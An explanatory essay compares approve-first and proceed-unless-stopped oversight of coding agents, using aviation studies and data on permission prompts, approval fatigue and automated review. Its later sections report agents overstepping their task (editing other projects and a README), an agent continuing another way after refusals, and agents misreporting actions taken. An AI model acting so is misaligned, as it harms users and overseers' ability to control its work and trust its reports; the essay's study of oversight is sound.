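# Approve First or Proceed Unless Stopped: Choosing an Oversight Regime for Coding and Operations Agents

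## The two regimes and where they come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing a file or restarting a server, to complete a task. Coding agents edit files and run commands to complete software tasks, while operations agents diagnose and change running services. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work, and there are two basic arrangements. Under management by consent, the agent may take an action only after a person approves it. Under management by exception, the agent acts on its own, and a person may veto, stop or reverse what it does. Aviation researchers used both terms decades before coding agents existed, and management by exception goes back further, to advice for factory managers.

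Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to move customers' email addresses from a crowded database table to a new one. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The script's last line deletes the old column. At 12:50, the script is ready to run on the production database, which real customers use.

Under consent, the agent shows the engineer the command and asks for permission before running it. She can read the script, notice that the copying step skips every account with two addresses, and refuse. If she has gone to lunch, the migration and the release that depends on it are delayed until she returns.

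Under management by exception, the migration runs at ten to one. If she is watching the output, she may see that the row counts disagree and kill the script before it deletes the column. If she is at lunch, she finds out when she gets back. Once the column is deleted, she can still restore it if there is a backup. A variant gives her a veto window, which is a fixed delay between announcing an action and carrying it out. The software announces the migration, waits five minutes, and then runs it unless she cancels. This is still management by exception, because the migration goes ahead if she does nothing.

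The quickest way to tell which regime is in force is to see what the agent does when the supervisor (the person who approves, watches or stops it) does not respond. Under consent the agent leaves the database alone, while under exception it goes ahead and changes it. A supervisor's absence therefore delays the work under consent and may lead to lost data under exception. A supervisor who is present may still be inattentive, since people who answer many requests may start to approve them unread, a problem called approval fatigue.

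### From factory reports to the cockpit

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods's study of future air traffic control, traces exception management to advice on paperwork, first from the engineer Henry Towne in 1886 and then from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In 1911, Taylor advised that a manager should see "only condensed, summarized, and invariably comparative reports". An assistant would first mark any results that departed from past averages, whether especially good or bad. The manager could then review the state of the works in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy.

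Taylor's manager learned of events after they had happened and relied on an assistant to decide which were unusual. Supervisory control, which engineers developed in the 1970s, kept both features. A person gives a machine its goals, lets it run for a while and steps in from time to time, and a computer does the assistant's job of picking out exceptions.

Dekker and Woods think the exchange lost the distinction between anomalies and exceptions. A computer can flag an anomaly, which they define as behaviour of the underlying process that departs from what people expect. They use "exception" for a judgment about how well whoever is in charge of the problem is handling it, or is likely to handle it. In the migration, a query that suddenly runs slowly is an anomaly, while an agent that responds by cutting off every other user of the database is an exception. A simple threshold will catch the slow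 query, but recognising the bad response requires some understanding of what the agent is trying to do.

By the end of the 1980s, an airliner's flight computers could fly most of a route. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum, places the two regimes on a scale from direct manual control to autonomous operation. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has given it but "requires consent from its manager before instituting successive phases of flight", or before certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission needs, and does so unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems of the time already worked by exception, and would conduct the entire programmed flight unless the crew entered a change. Billings had one clear example of management by consent, the Airbus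 A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. Billings knew of no earlier case in aircraft automation.

Billings saw advantages in requiring consent, mostly in keeping pilots attentive. By cutting pilots' workload, automation had also made them less involved in the flight, and even good pilots get tired or distracted. Pilots would resent and bypass tasks that existed only to prove they were awake, but enabling the next phase of a flight is a real task. Billings also expected consent to matter more once "smart" decision-making systems arrived, because people would need to monitor them closely for a long time. But the consent had to be informed, and Billings wrote that designers still needed fundamental research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

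The memorandum applies management by consent too broadly in one place. Billings remarks that the idea, taken to its logical conclusion, covers even yaw damping (the automatic correction of an aircraft's side-to-side swing) in older aircraft, since the pilots can switch it off. But a device that acts continuously without asking, and that pilots can switch off, is managed by exception. If an off switch were enough for consent, any agent with a stop button would be under management by consent, and the distinction would be useless.

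### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank had already published a finer scale than Billings's in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles. They described the options between manual operation and full autonomy because a fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the day. Later authors mostly reprint a simplified version of their list, shown below with a right-hand column relating it to the two regimes.

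| Level | What the computer does | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Exception, with a veto window |
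| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Exception, after the fact |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Exception, if the person thinks to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | No dependable supervision |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Full autonomy |

The important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the human keeps the final say up to level 5, but this is no longer assured from level 6. One of Inagaki's examples of level 6 is a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up and takes over the controls if the pilot does not react. The designers want silence to mean "go ahead" because a pilot who does not react may be unable to.

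Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, use the same boundary, calling level 5 "consent" and level 6 "exception." In the most automated version of their drone simulation, software armed and fired the weapons of four aircraft by itself, and a box on the screen let the operator veto each of these actions up to 30 seconds in advance. They do not apply "exception" to level 7, but it fits there too, because the action still goes ahead without anybody's approval, and the person can only stop what comes next or undo what has already happened.

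At level 6, the supervisor has to be present at a moment the agent picks and understand the proposed action before the window closes, but cancelling leaves nothing to undo because the action hasn't started. At level 7, nobody needs to be present when the action starts, but the supervisor needs a prompt and accurate report, enough knowledge to recognise damage in it, and a way to reverse the action. The time to harm, meaning the time from the start of an action until nobody can prevent its damage, may be hours for a slow memory leak and seconds for a deleted column with no backup.

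There is a little quantitative evidence that workload differs between the levels. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear reactor, with the automation at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 had the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload. The operators were also simulated, and the published comparison covers speed and workload, so it doesn't show how often a real person would catch a wrong action at either level.

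The wording of level 6 has also drifted. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the detailed 1978 table, where the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the simplified list, the human has a restricted time to veto. Plenty of time has to be enough for the supervisor, whereas a restricted time may be whatever the schedule allows. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table lists no human function for stopping the computer, although the description presupposes one. Without a working cancel button, a system with a veto window is effectively at level 7, except that it gives advance notice.

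### How an agent acts, and where a person can enter

Language-model agents fit this scheme fairly well, because of how they act. Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, documents the cycle for its own product:

1. The user's request goes to the model, together with descriptions of the tools it may use.
2. The model replies with text, with a tool call, or with both. A tool call is a structured request to do something specific, such as run a command or edit a file.
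3. The software around the model checks whether its permission settings allow the call.
4. If they do, the software runs the call.
5. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix some failing tests. The model calls for a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, and all three pass. A final plain-text reply ends the run. The example takes four passes through the cycle, and a larger job can chain dozens of calls.

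So the model only produces a request, and conventional software decides whether to execute it on the database. Consent to a single action is given or refused between those two steps. A refusal does not end the task. The model receives it as the result of its call, then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An engineer who refuses the migration may soon see a different command with much the same effect.

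A person can enter the cycle at five points. The first is before the task starts, when somebody writes standing rules that allow, ask about or forbid a whole type of action. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips nearly all prompts. The user can also cap the number of cycles or the money spent. These rules and limits determine whether consent or exception will govern the actions that follow, but are not themselves either one.

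The next opportunity is the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and explores, then presents what it intends to do. In most set-ups, it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. When users approve the plan, they also choose the regime for the work that follows. One option lets the agent proceed without routine prompts, and another has the user review each edit. Users seem to engage with plans, rejecting 39% of them but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

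In Manual mode, Claude Code then shows a permission prompt (a request to allow one particular action) before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network. This matches level 5 almost exactly.

The last two points of entry belong to management by exception. A person can follow the agent's calls and results as they appear and interrupt it, or review what changed after it has finished. Claude Code has a mode for this later review, in which edits go through without a prompt and the user inspects the diffs afterwards. By late 2026 the default for interactive sessions had moved further in the same direction, to a mode in which a separate model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in place of the person.

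### Different regimes for different actions

The scale does not support describing a whole agent as "at level 5" or "at level 7". Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover all the activity of complex systems. An agent that makes sixty tool calls takes sixty such steps, and there is no reason to treat reading a file like deleting a database table.

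Aviation also varies the level of automation by function. Billings describes pilots who set the engine thrust by hand while the autopilot steers, and notes that the right range of options may vary from one function to another. Cummings and Mitchell criticise earlier drone studies for assigning a single level of automation to flying, navigating and managing the mission, which made it hard to tell what had helped the operator. In their own experiment, they kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the automation of mission management. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent but shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

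Coding agents already mix regimes within a session. When a user of Claude Code turns on automatic acceptance of edits, changes to files in the working directory proceed unless the user stops them, while most other shell commands still wait for approval. Claude Code applies the session's permission mode before it checks the rules that allow particular tools, so in a permissive mode, a short list of allowed tools does not block the others. Anthropic also chose to let the edit mode run commands that delete files in the working directory, but a team with uncommitted work there might well prefer to require approval for deletion.

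The regime should therefore be chosen for each action class, a group of actions whose consequences are similar enough to share one. The engineer with the migration can let the agent edit the script freely and still write a rule that requires approval before any migration runs in production. She might let the agent run the same command unsupervised on a test copy, because she can rebuild that copy in minutes, while the customers' addresses in production may exist nowhere else.

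## Approval before action: does the approver understand what is approved?

A rule that requires approval before any migration runs in production guarantees only that the agent will ask. Whether the customers' addresses survive then depends on the engineer, who has four things to do:

1. Read the proposal, which is usually a command or a set of edits with a line of description.
2. Predict what it will do, both to the database and to anything else it touches.
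3. Compare that prediction with what she wants, including wishes she never put into words, such as keeping every address.
4. Approve or refuse.

The action has not happened yet, so at the third step the approver can only compare her goal with her own prediction. If she believes the script copies every address before it deletes the old column, she will approve it, even though the script actually skips every account with two addresses. Asking her again would not help, because she would make the same prediction.

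How well the approver predicts an action's effects therefore limits her catch rate, the share of harmful actions that she blocks. If she approves everything that looks harmless to her and foresees the damage from half of the harmful actions, she will block at most half of them. She can block more only by refusing whatever she cannot explain, and then she will also refuse many harmless actions (false blocks). Consent is informed when the approver knows, before answering, every effect that would change her answer. Billings made this a condition of management by consent in 1991, and experiments with airline pilots later in the decade showed how hard it is to meet.

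### What the pilots missed

In a survey, airline pilots preferred automation that asks for their approval before it acts, and the reason they cited most was control. They had some reason to want it, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them before, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both. But a survey of preferences cannot show whether pilots would notice a bad proposal when asked to approve it.

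Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this in a simulator. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots were each to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a different planted conflict that the pilots had to notice to stop the automation from going ahead. The experimenters also looked at the effects of time pressure and display design. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had used a similar method, sending pilots clearances that they should have rejected and recording whether they noticed.

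The conflicts were of two types defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another constraint or regulation, or it may be impossible, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, or more, or something different. The skipped accounts in the engineer's migration are an implementation conflict, while deleting a column that the billing software still reads would be a goal conflict.

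Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an aircraft that is descending with altitude restrictions stored in its flight computer when the controller moves it to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, some flight computers delete all the restrictions. Their designers assumed that a change of runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which would require a new descent profile. The controller still expects the aircraft to follow the restrictions, and a pilot who doesn't know they are gone will break one.

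Pilots miss this because of how they monitor. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all the instruments and instead check the indications that would confirm what they expect. That works well enough when the automation does too little, because a pilot who looks for the new runway will notice if the computer has kept the old one. But when the computer enters the new runway and also makes an extra change, every check succeeds, and the pilot has no reason to look where the extra change appears.

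Better information would help, but approvers can still miss it. Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page needed to detect one error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Highlighting a change doesn't guarantee that anyone sees it either. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots fail to detect 30–40% of changes in the autopilot's mode, even though a green box briefly appears around each new mode.

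*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation that seems to rest on the same experiment, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, less intuitively, to low trust in the automation. Detection also did not improve steadily with experience, as pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to notice the automation behaving incorrectly. Perhaps they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

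When a system loaded clearances into the flight computers automatically, pilots knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed unexpectedly, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to troubleshoot it. An engineer may similarly be less aware of which database a command affects when a coding agent writes the whole command and asks her to approve it, because she would have had to look up the database's name to type the command herself. However, Olson also cites research suggesting that automation can improve pilots' understanding of the overall route by freeing them from the details of control.

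In the survey, pilots wanted to hand over more when time was short, but in the simulator, time pressure also made their consent less informed. This does not show that management by exception would have served them better, since a pilot too rushed to spot a bad proposal may also be too rushed to spot a bad action. Olson and Sarter also planted a conflict in every descent, so their experiment is better evidence of what people miss than of how often they miss it in ordinary work, where most proposals are sound and the approver has even less reason to expect a bad one.

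### What developers can see, and when

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions about permissions. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

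These answers are consistent if people understand the part of an agent's work that they can see. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Practitioners can see edits, test results, logs and any reasoning the agent displays. They are much less sure how the agent decides what to do or when to ask permission, where their data goes, and what subagents (helpers the main agent starts) are doing in the background.

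Most of what approvers can see of an agent's work arrives too late to inform their approval. To understand that work, 73.9% of respondents review the agent's changes and 67.0% read its reasoning, logs or history. When a permission prompt appears, however, the proposed action has not yet produced any changes or logs, so the approver has only the request to go on. One interviewee recalled approving an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

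An approval request may describe the action incorrectly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip and filling in a spreadsheet. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it had carried out. One agent reported choosing 4 July as a start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who had approved the listed action would have approved a different booking from the one the agent made.

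With so little information, practitioners use rough cues. Salerno and colleagues found that 47.7% believe they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% skim them. When reviewing a request, 31.8% check which file it names, 25.2% focus on the command or title, and 20.6% approve by default. Respondents could pick more than one answer. Requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges make 76.6% more careful, and unexpected requests make 63.6% more careful.

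Respondents also judge a request by its scope and setting. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and over 80% are more willing when the scope has clear bounds or the agent is working in an isolated environment. A request that doesn't fit the task makes 67.3% less willing. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act as the system's administrator. Fewer (23.4%) would never allow deletion, though 69.2% are less likely to allow it. All these figures are self-reported by volunteers recruited partly from online forums about AI agents, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than 47.7%.

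These are sensible rules of thumb. They work when the request shows what kind of action is proposed, but a short command often doesn't show that.

### A test command that deletes the customers

Suppose the engineer asks her agent to fix a bug in the code that looks up addresses. The agent edits one function and then asks to run `make test`, which it describes as "Run the test suite". She expects this to try the code on made-up data and print a list of passes and failures, which is what she wants, so she approves.

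The command looks up "test" in a file of build instructions, where a colleague defined it as two steps. The first step runs a script called `prepare.sh`, which deletes every table in a database and rebuilds it with sample customers, so that each run starts from the same data. The second step runs the tests. The script finds the database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which on most days points to a copy on the engineer's own machine. This morning she changed it to production to count the accounts with two addresses, then started the agent from the same terminal window, so its commands inherited the setting. The script therefore deletes the real customer data and replaces it with the sample data, on which all the tests pass.

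This is an implementation conflict in which the automation does more than the approver expects, the type that pilots were worst at detecting. The practitioners' cues would not have helped either, because there is no file name in the request, there is nothing about writing or deleting in the command or its title, and running tests fits the task. To predict the damage, she would have had to read the build instructions and the script, and remember what she did to a setting three hours earlier. Afterwards, she sees the result she expected and has no reason to look further.

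A more useful prompt would show the command's effects along with its name. Here, it would state that the command deletes all the tables in the production database and that the last backup is from 2 a.m. Salerno and colleagues similarly propose that prompts state whether the user can roll an action back, and how. Developers could build this fairly easily for common operations such as deleting a file. It is much harder for scripts, because software cannot determine everything an arbitrary script will do without running it. When the tool cannot identify a script's effects, the prompt could at least state this, which would give the supervisor a reason to open the script. The colleague who wrote `prepare.sh` could also have restricted it to a test copy of the database, which would protect the customers whether or not anybody reads the prompt.

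### Within the permissions, beyond the task

The engineer in that example approved the command, so the agent broke no permission. Agents can also exceed their task while using permissions that users granted deliberately. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README (its introductory document). This is overreach, meaning action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, and a system that checks only permissions won't stop it.

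Permissions and tasks describe different things. A permission covers resources and operations, such as editing files in a certain folder, while a task has a purpose. A rule about folders may not distinguish an edit that serves the purpose from one that doesn't. Narrower permissions help, and 56.1% of the survey's respondents asked for finer control. Limiting the agent to one project would have prevented the changes to the others, but it would not have protected the README, which belonged to the project the agent was supposed to be working on.

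In principle, approving each action closes this gap, because the supervisor can judge every request against the task. But a supervisor who refuses a request may not know what the agent does instead. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. The agent may have done nothing wrong, since users often want it to find another way, for instance when it can finish the job without the confidential file it first asked for.

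The agent cannot tell from a bare "no" whether the user objects to the command or to the whole approach. If the engineer refuses a command that deletes the old column, she may mean "not with this script" or "not until the billing software has moved". Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users distinguish the two. Pilots had a comparable difficulty with automation, which they found harder to redirect than to stop. Olson cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems they reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

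### Approving a plan, a checkpoint or a single action

A supervisor can approve a whole plan, the next stretch of work at a checkpoint, or one action at a time, and has different evidence to judge in each case.

A plan shows what the agent intends. When the engineer reads "delete the old email column", she may remember that the billing software still uses it and say so before the agent starts work. Reviewing plans is therefore a good way to catch goal conflicts, and users reject plans far more often than individual requests. But reviewing the plan cannot reveal that the script will skip accounts, because the agent has not written the script yet.

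A request to approve a single action shows the supervisor the exact command or edit, so this form of approval is the most likely to catch the faulty copying step before it runs. However, she has to work out the effects herself, and she sees only one small step out of perhaps sixty, each of which may look reasonable alone.

At a checkpoint, the agent stops after several actions and the supervisor inspects the results. She can see what the actions did instead of having to predict it, but she can no longer prevent any damage they caused. The agent took those steps under management by exception and needs consent only to continue.

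Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put such checkpoints to save time. In their small first study, participants who found a wrong result went back through the agent's history from the beginning, located the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step had little appeal either, and one said they would rather do the job themselves.

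Their model assumes that each step has some probability of being right, and that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. The chance that a series of steps is all correct is therefore the product of their probabilities. For 12 steps that each succeed 91% of the time, it is about 32%. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time to confirm the result to the time to find an error and redo the work, weighted by the probability that each step is the first to go wrong. An algorithm then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. In the paper's five-step illustration, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85–90%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second, third and fifth.

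If an agent takes 12 ten-second steps and gets the second one wrong, a user who checks only at the end must wait 110 seconds for it to redo 11 steps. A check after the fourth step would cut that to three steps and 30 seconds. If only the twelfth step is wrong, each earlier check just adds a little time.

In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker because participants only had to think about the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

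The result supports checkpoints over a single review at the end, at least for agents that make many mistakes. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the model assumed success rates of 87.5–93% per step. At 99% per step, a 12-step task would succeed 89% of the time, and the same model would yield fewer checks. Zhou and colleagues did not test approval of every action, so their study does not show how it compares with checkpoints. They also measured time in a setting where the agent could redo any step that went wrong, and average time saved is a poor guide when a mistake cannot be undone.

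Users may misjudge where checks are needed. Participants expected the shopping task to need few checks because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it. People can also notice a bad result without finding its cause. In three trials of the first study, participants saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but never identified the original error, because the agent kept going and they assumed it would correct itself.

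For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might need mandatory checkpoints, however accurate the agent seems. In the migration, the checkpoint belongs after the script has copied the addresses and before it deletes the old column. The engineer could then count the addresses in both tables, see that some are missing from the new one, and refuse the deletion while the old column still holds them.

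## Approval fatigue: what happens when people are asked too often

Counting the addresses before the deletion protects them only if the engineer reads the counts. If she has already approved forty harmless requests that day, she may approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans they saw.

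Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it, because most requests are probably harmless and should be approved.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. One supervisor reads them all and refuses the 10 harmful ones, plus 20 others because she would rather do the job differently. Another refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first catches every harmful request and the second catches, on average, 3% of them.

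Comparing prompts with plans doesn't settle the matter either, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it just to revise one, whereas a request to run the tests offers little to revise. Rejected plans show that people object when they want a change, but not how closely they read a shell command. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that attention is getting worse, since Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same users or the same kinds of request.

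### Switching the prompts off

Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts hard to tolerate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By its count, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. It considers the two practically equivalent, because a Python script can delete a database as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

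These users have moved whole classes of action from approve-first to proceed-unless-stopped, and many probably did so mid-job to stop an interruption. The engineer might allow all Python commands one afternoon because the agent keeps asking to run a harmless formatting script. If the agent writes the migration as a Python script a month later, it will run on the production database without a prompt, even though she never decided that migrations were safe to run unsupervised.

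Some of this may be a deliberate change of regime. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have found that watching the agent works better for them than answering its questions. But people who had a bad experience early on may also have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions, which would skew the comparison.

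Interviewees in Salerno and colleagues' study gave a simpler reason. One said careful review defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the survey's respondents, 33.6% admitted they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). Nobody can tell from these reports how much automatic approval raises the risk without knowing how many sessions that used it went well.

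### One dangerous command among many

Testing whether people pay attention to approval requests requires including one that is known to be harmful. Anthropic did this before making review by a separate model the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

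The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
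| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the reviewer and the tester to allow a command would have stopped 943 (89.6%) of the dangerous commands. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person who clicks as these testers did would stop about one more dangerous command in every 175. The testers alone stopped 13.6%, and adding the reviewer would raise that to 89.6%.

The person adds so little partly because they tend to miss the same commands as the reviewer. The testers caught 6 of the reviewer's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on those commands as they did overall. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous. A supervisor who caught half of the reviewer's misses would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%.

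The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the position of the planted prompt. If it didn't, the late group may include more people who were hasty from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

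But fatigue explains only a small part of the poor result. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%.

The setting may explain some of the rest. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some of them more careful, but others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text of the announcement and "paid developers" in the caption of its chart. Finally, a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either side blocked commands it should have allowed.

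The experiment compares the automated reviewer with what Anthropic calls "an average user clicking through prompts". It doesn't show how well an expert would do if she read every command on a system she knows. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated reviewer was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the engineer's migration is one of those changes.

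Real sessions point in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The sessions came from users who had opted in to data use, and all had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. With the automated reviewer, the figure was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

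### Why some people catch far more

People did much better in a smaller experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant sorted their email, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

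One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. Much of the overreach they allowed was a single action that many travellers would welcome, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

In a second group, of 44 people, a model reviewed each action first, and the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all 7 overreach actions. People therefore decided about the overreach in both groups, so the comparison isn't evidence that human approval beats automated review. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 required actions.

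The remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. The second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

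The rules protected people so poorly because most of them only told the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions reached them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more. In the simulation, every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have been the ideal rule for those actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and wanting to judge each case was reasonable, but they judged less well than they might have hoped. When prompted, they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had said beforehand they would never allow but had then covered with an "ask" rule.

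It is unclear why these participants approved so much more than the others. The strictest people had written "never" rules, which left the more lenient ones to answer prompts, but this can't explain why the group as a whole let more overreach through. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control.

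The engineer's own rule about production migrations is also an "ask" rule. If she knows that no migration should delete a column on the same day it copies the data, she can forbid that in advance.

Yan's first group, who saw 18 prompts each, caught about 60% of the bad actions, and Anthropic's testers caught about 14%. Fatigue can explain little of this gap, because Anthropic's testers did poorly even early in their sessions, before they had much chance to get tired. In Yan's experiment, the group with the model saw 10 prompts each and blocked slightly less of the overreach than the first group. The group with standing rules saw about 11 and blocked the least. Fewer prompts might still help people who face hundreds a day, which Yan did not test.

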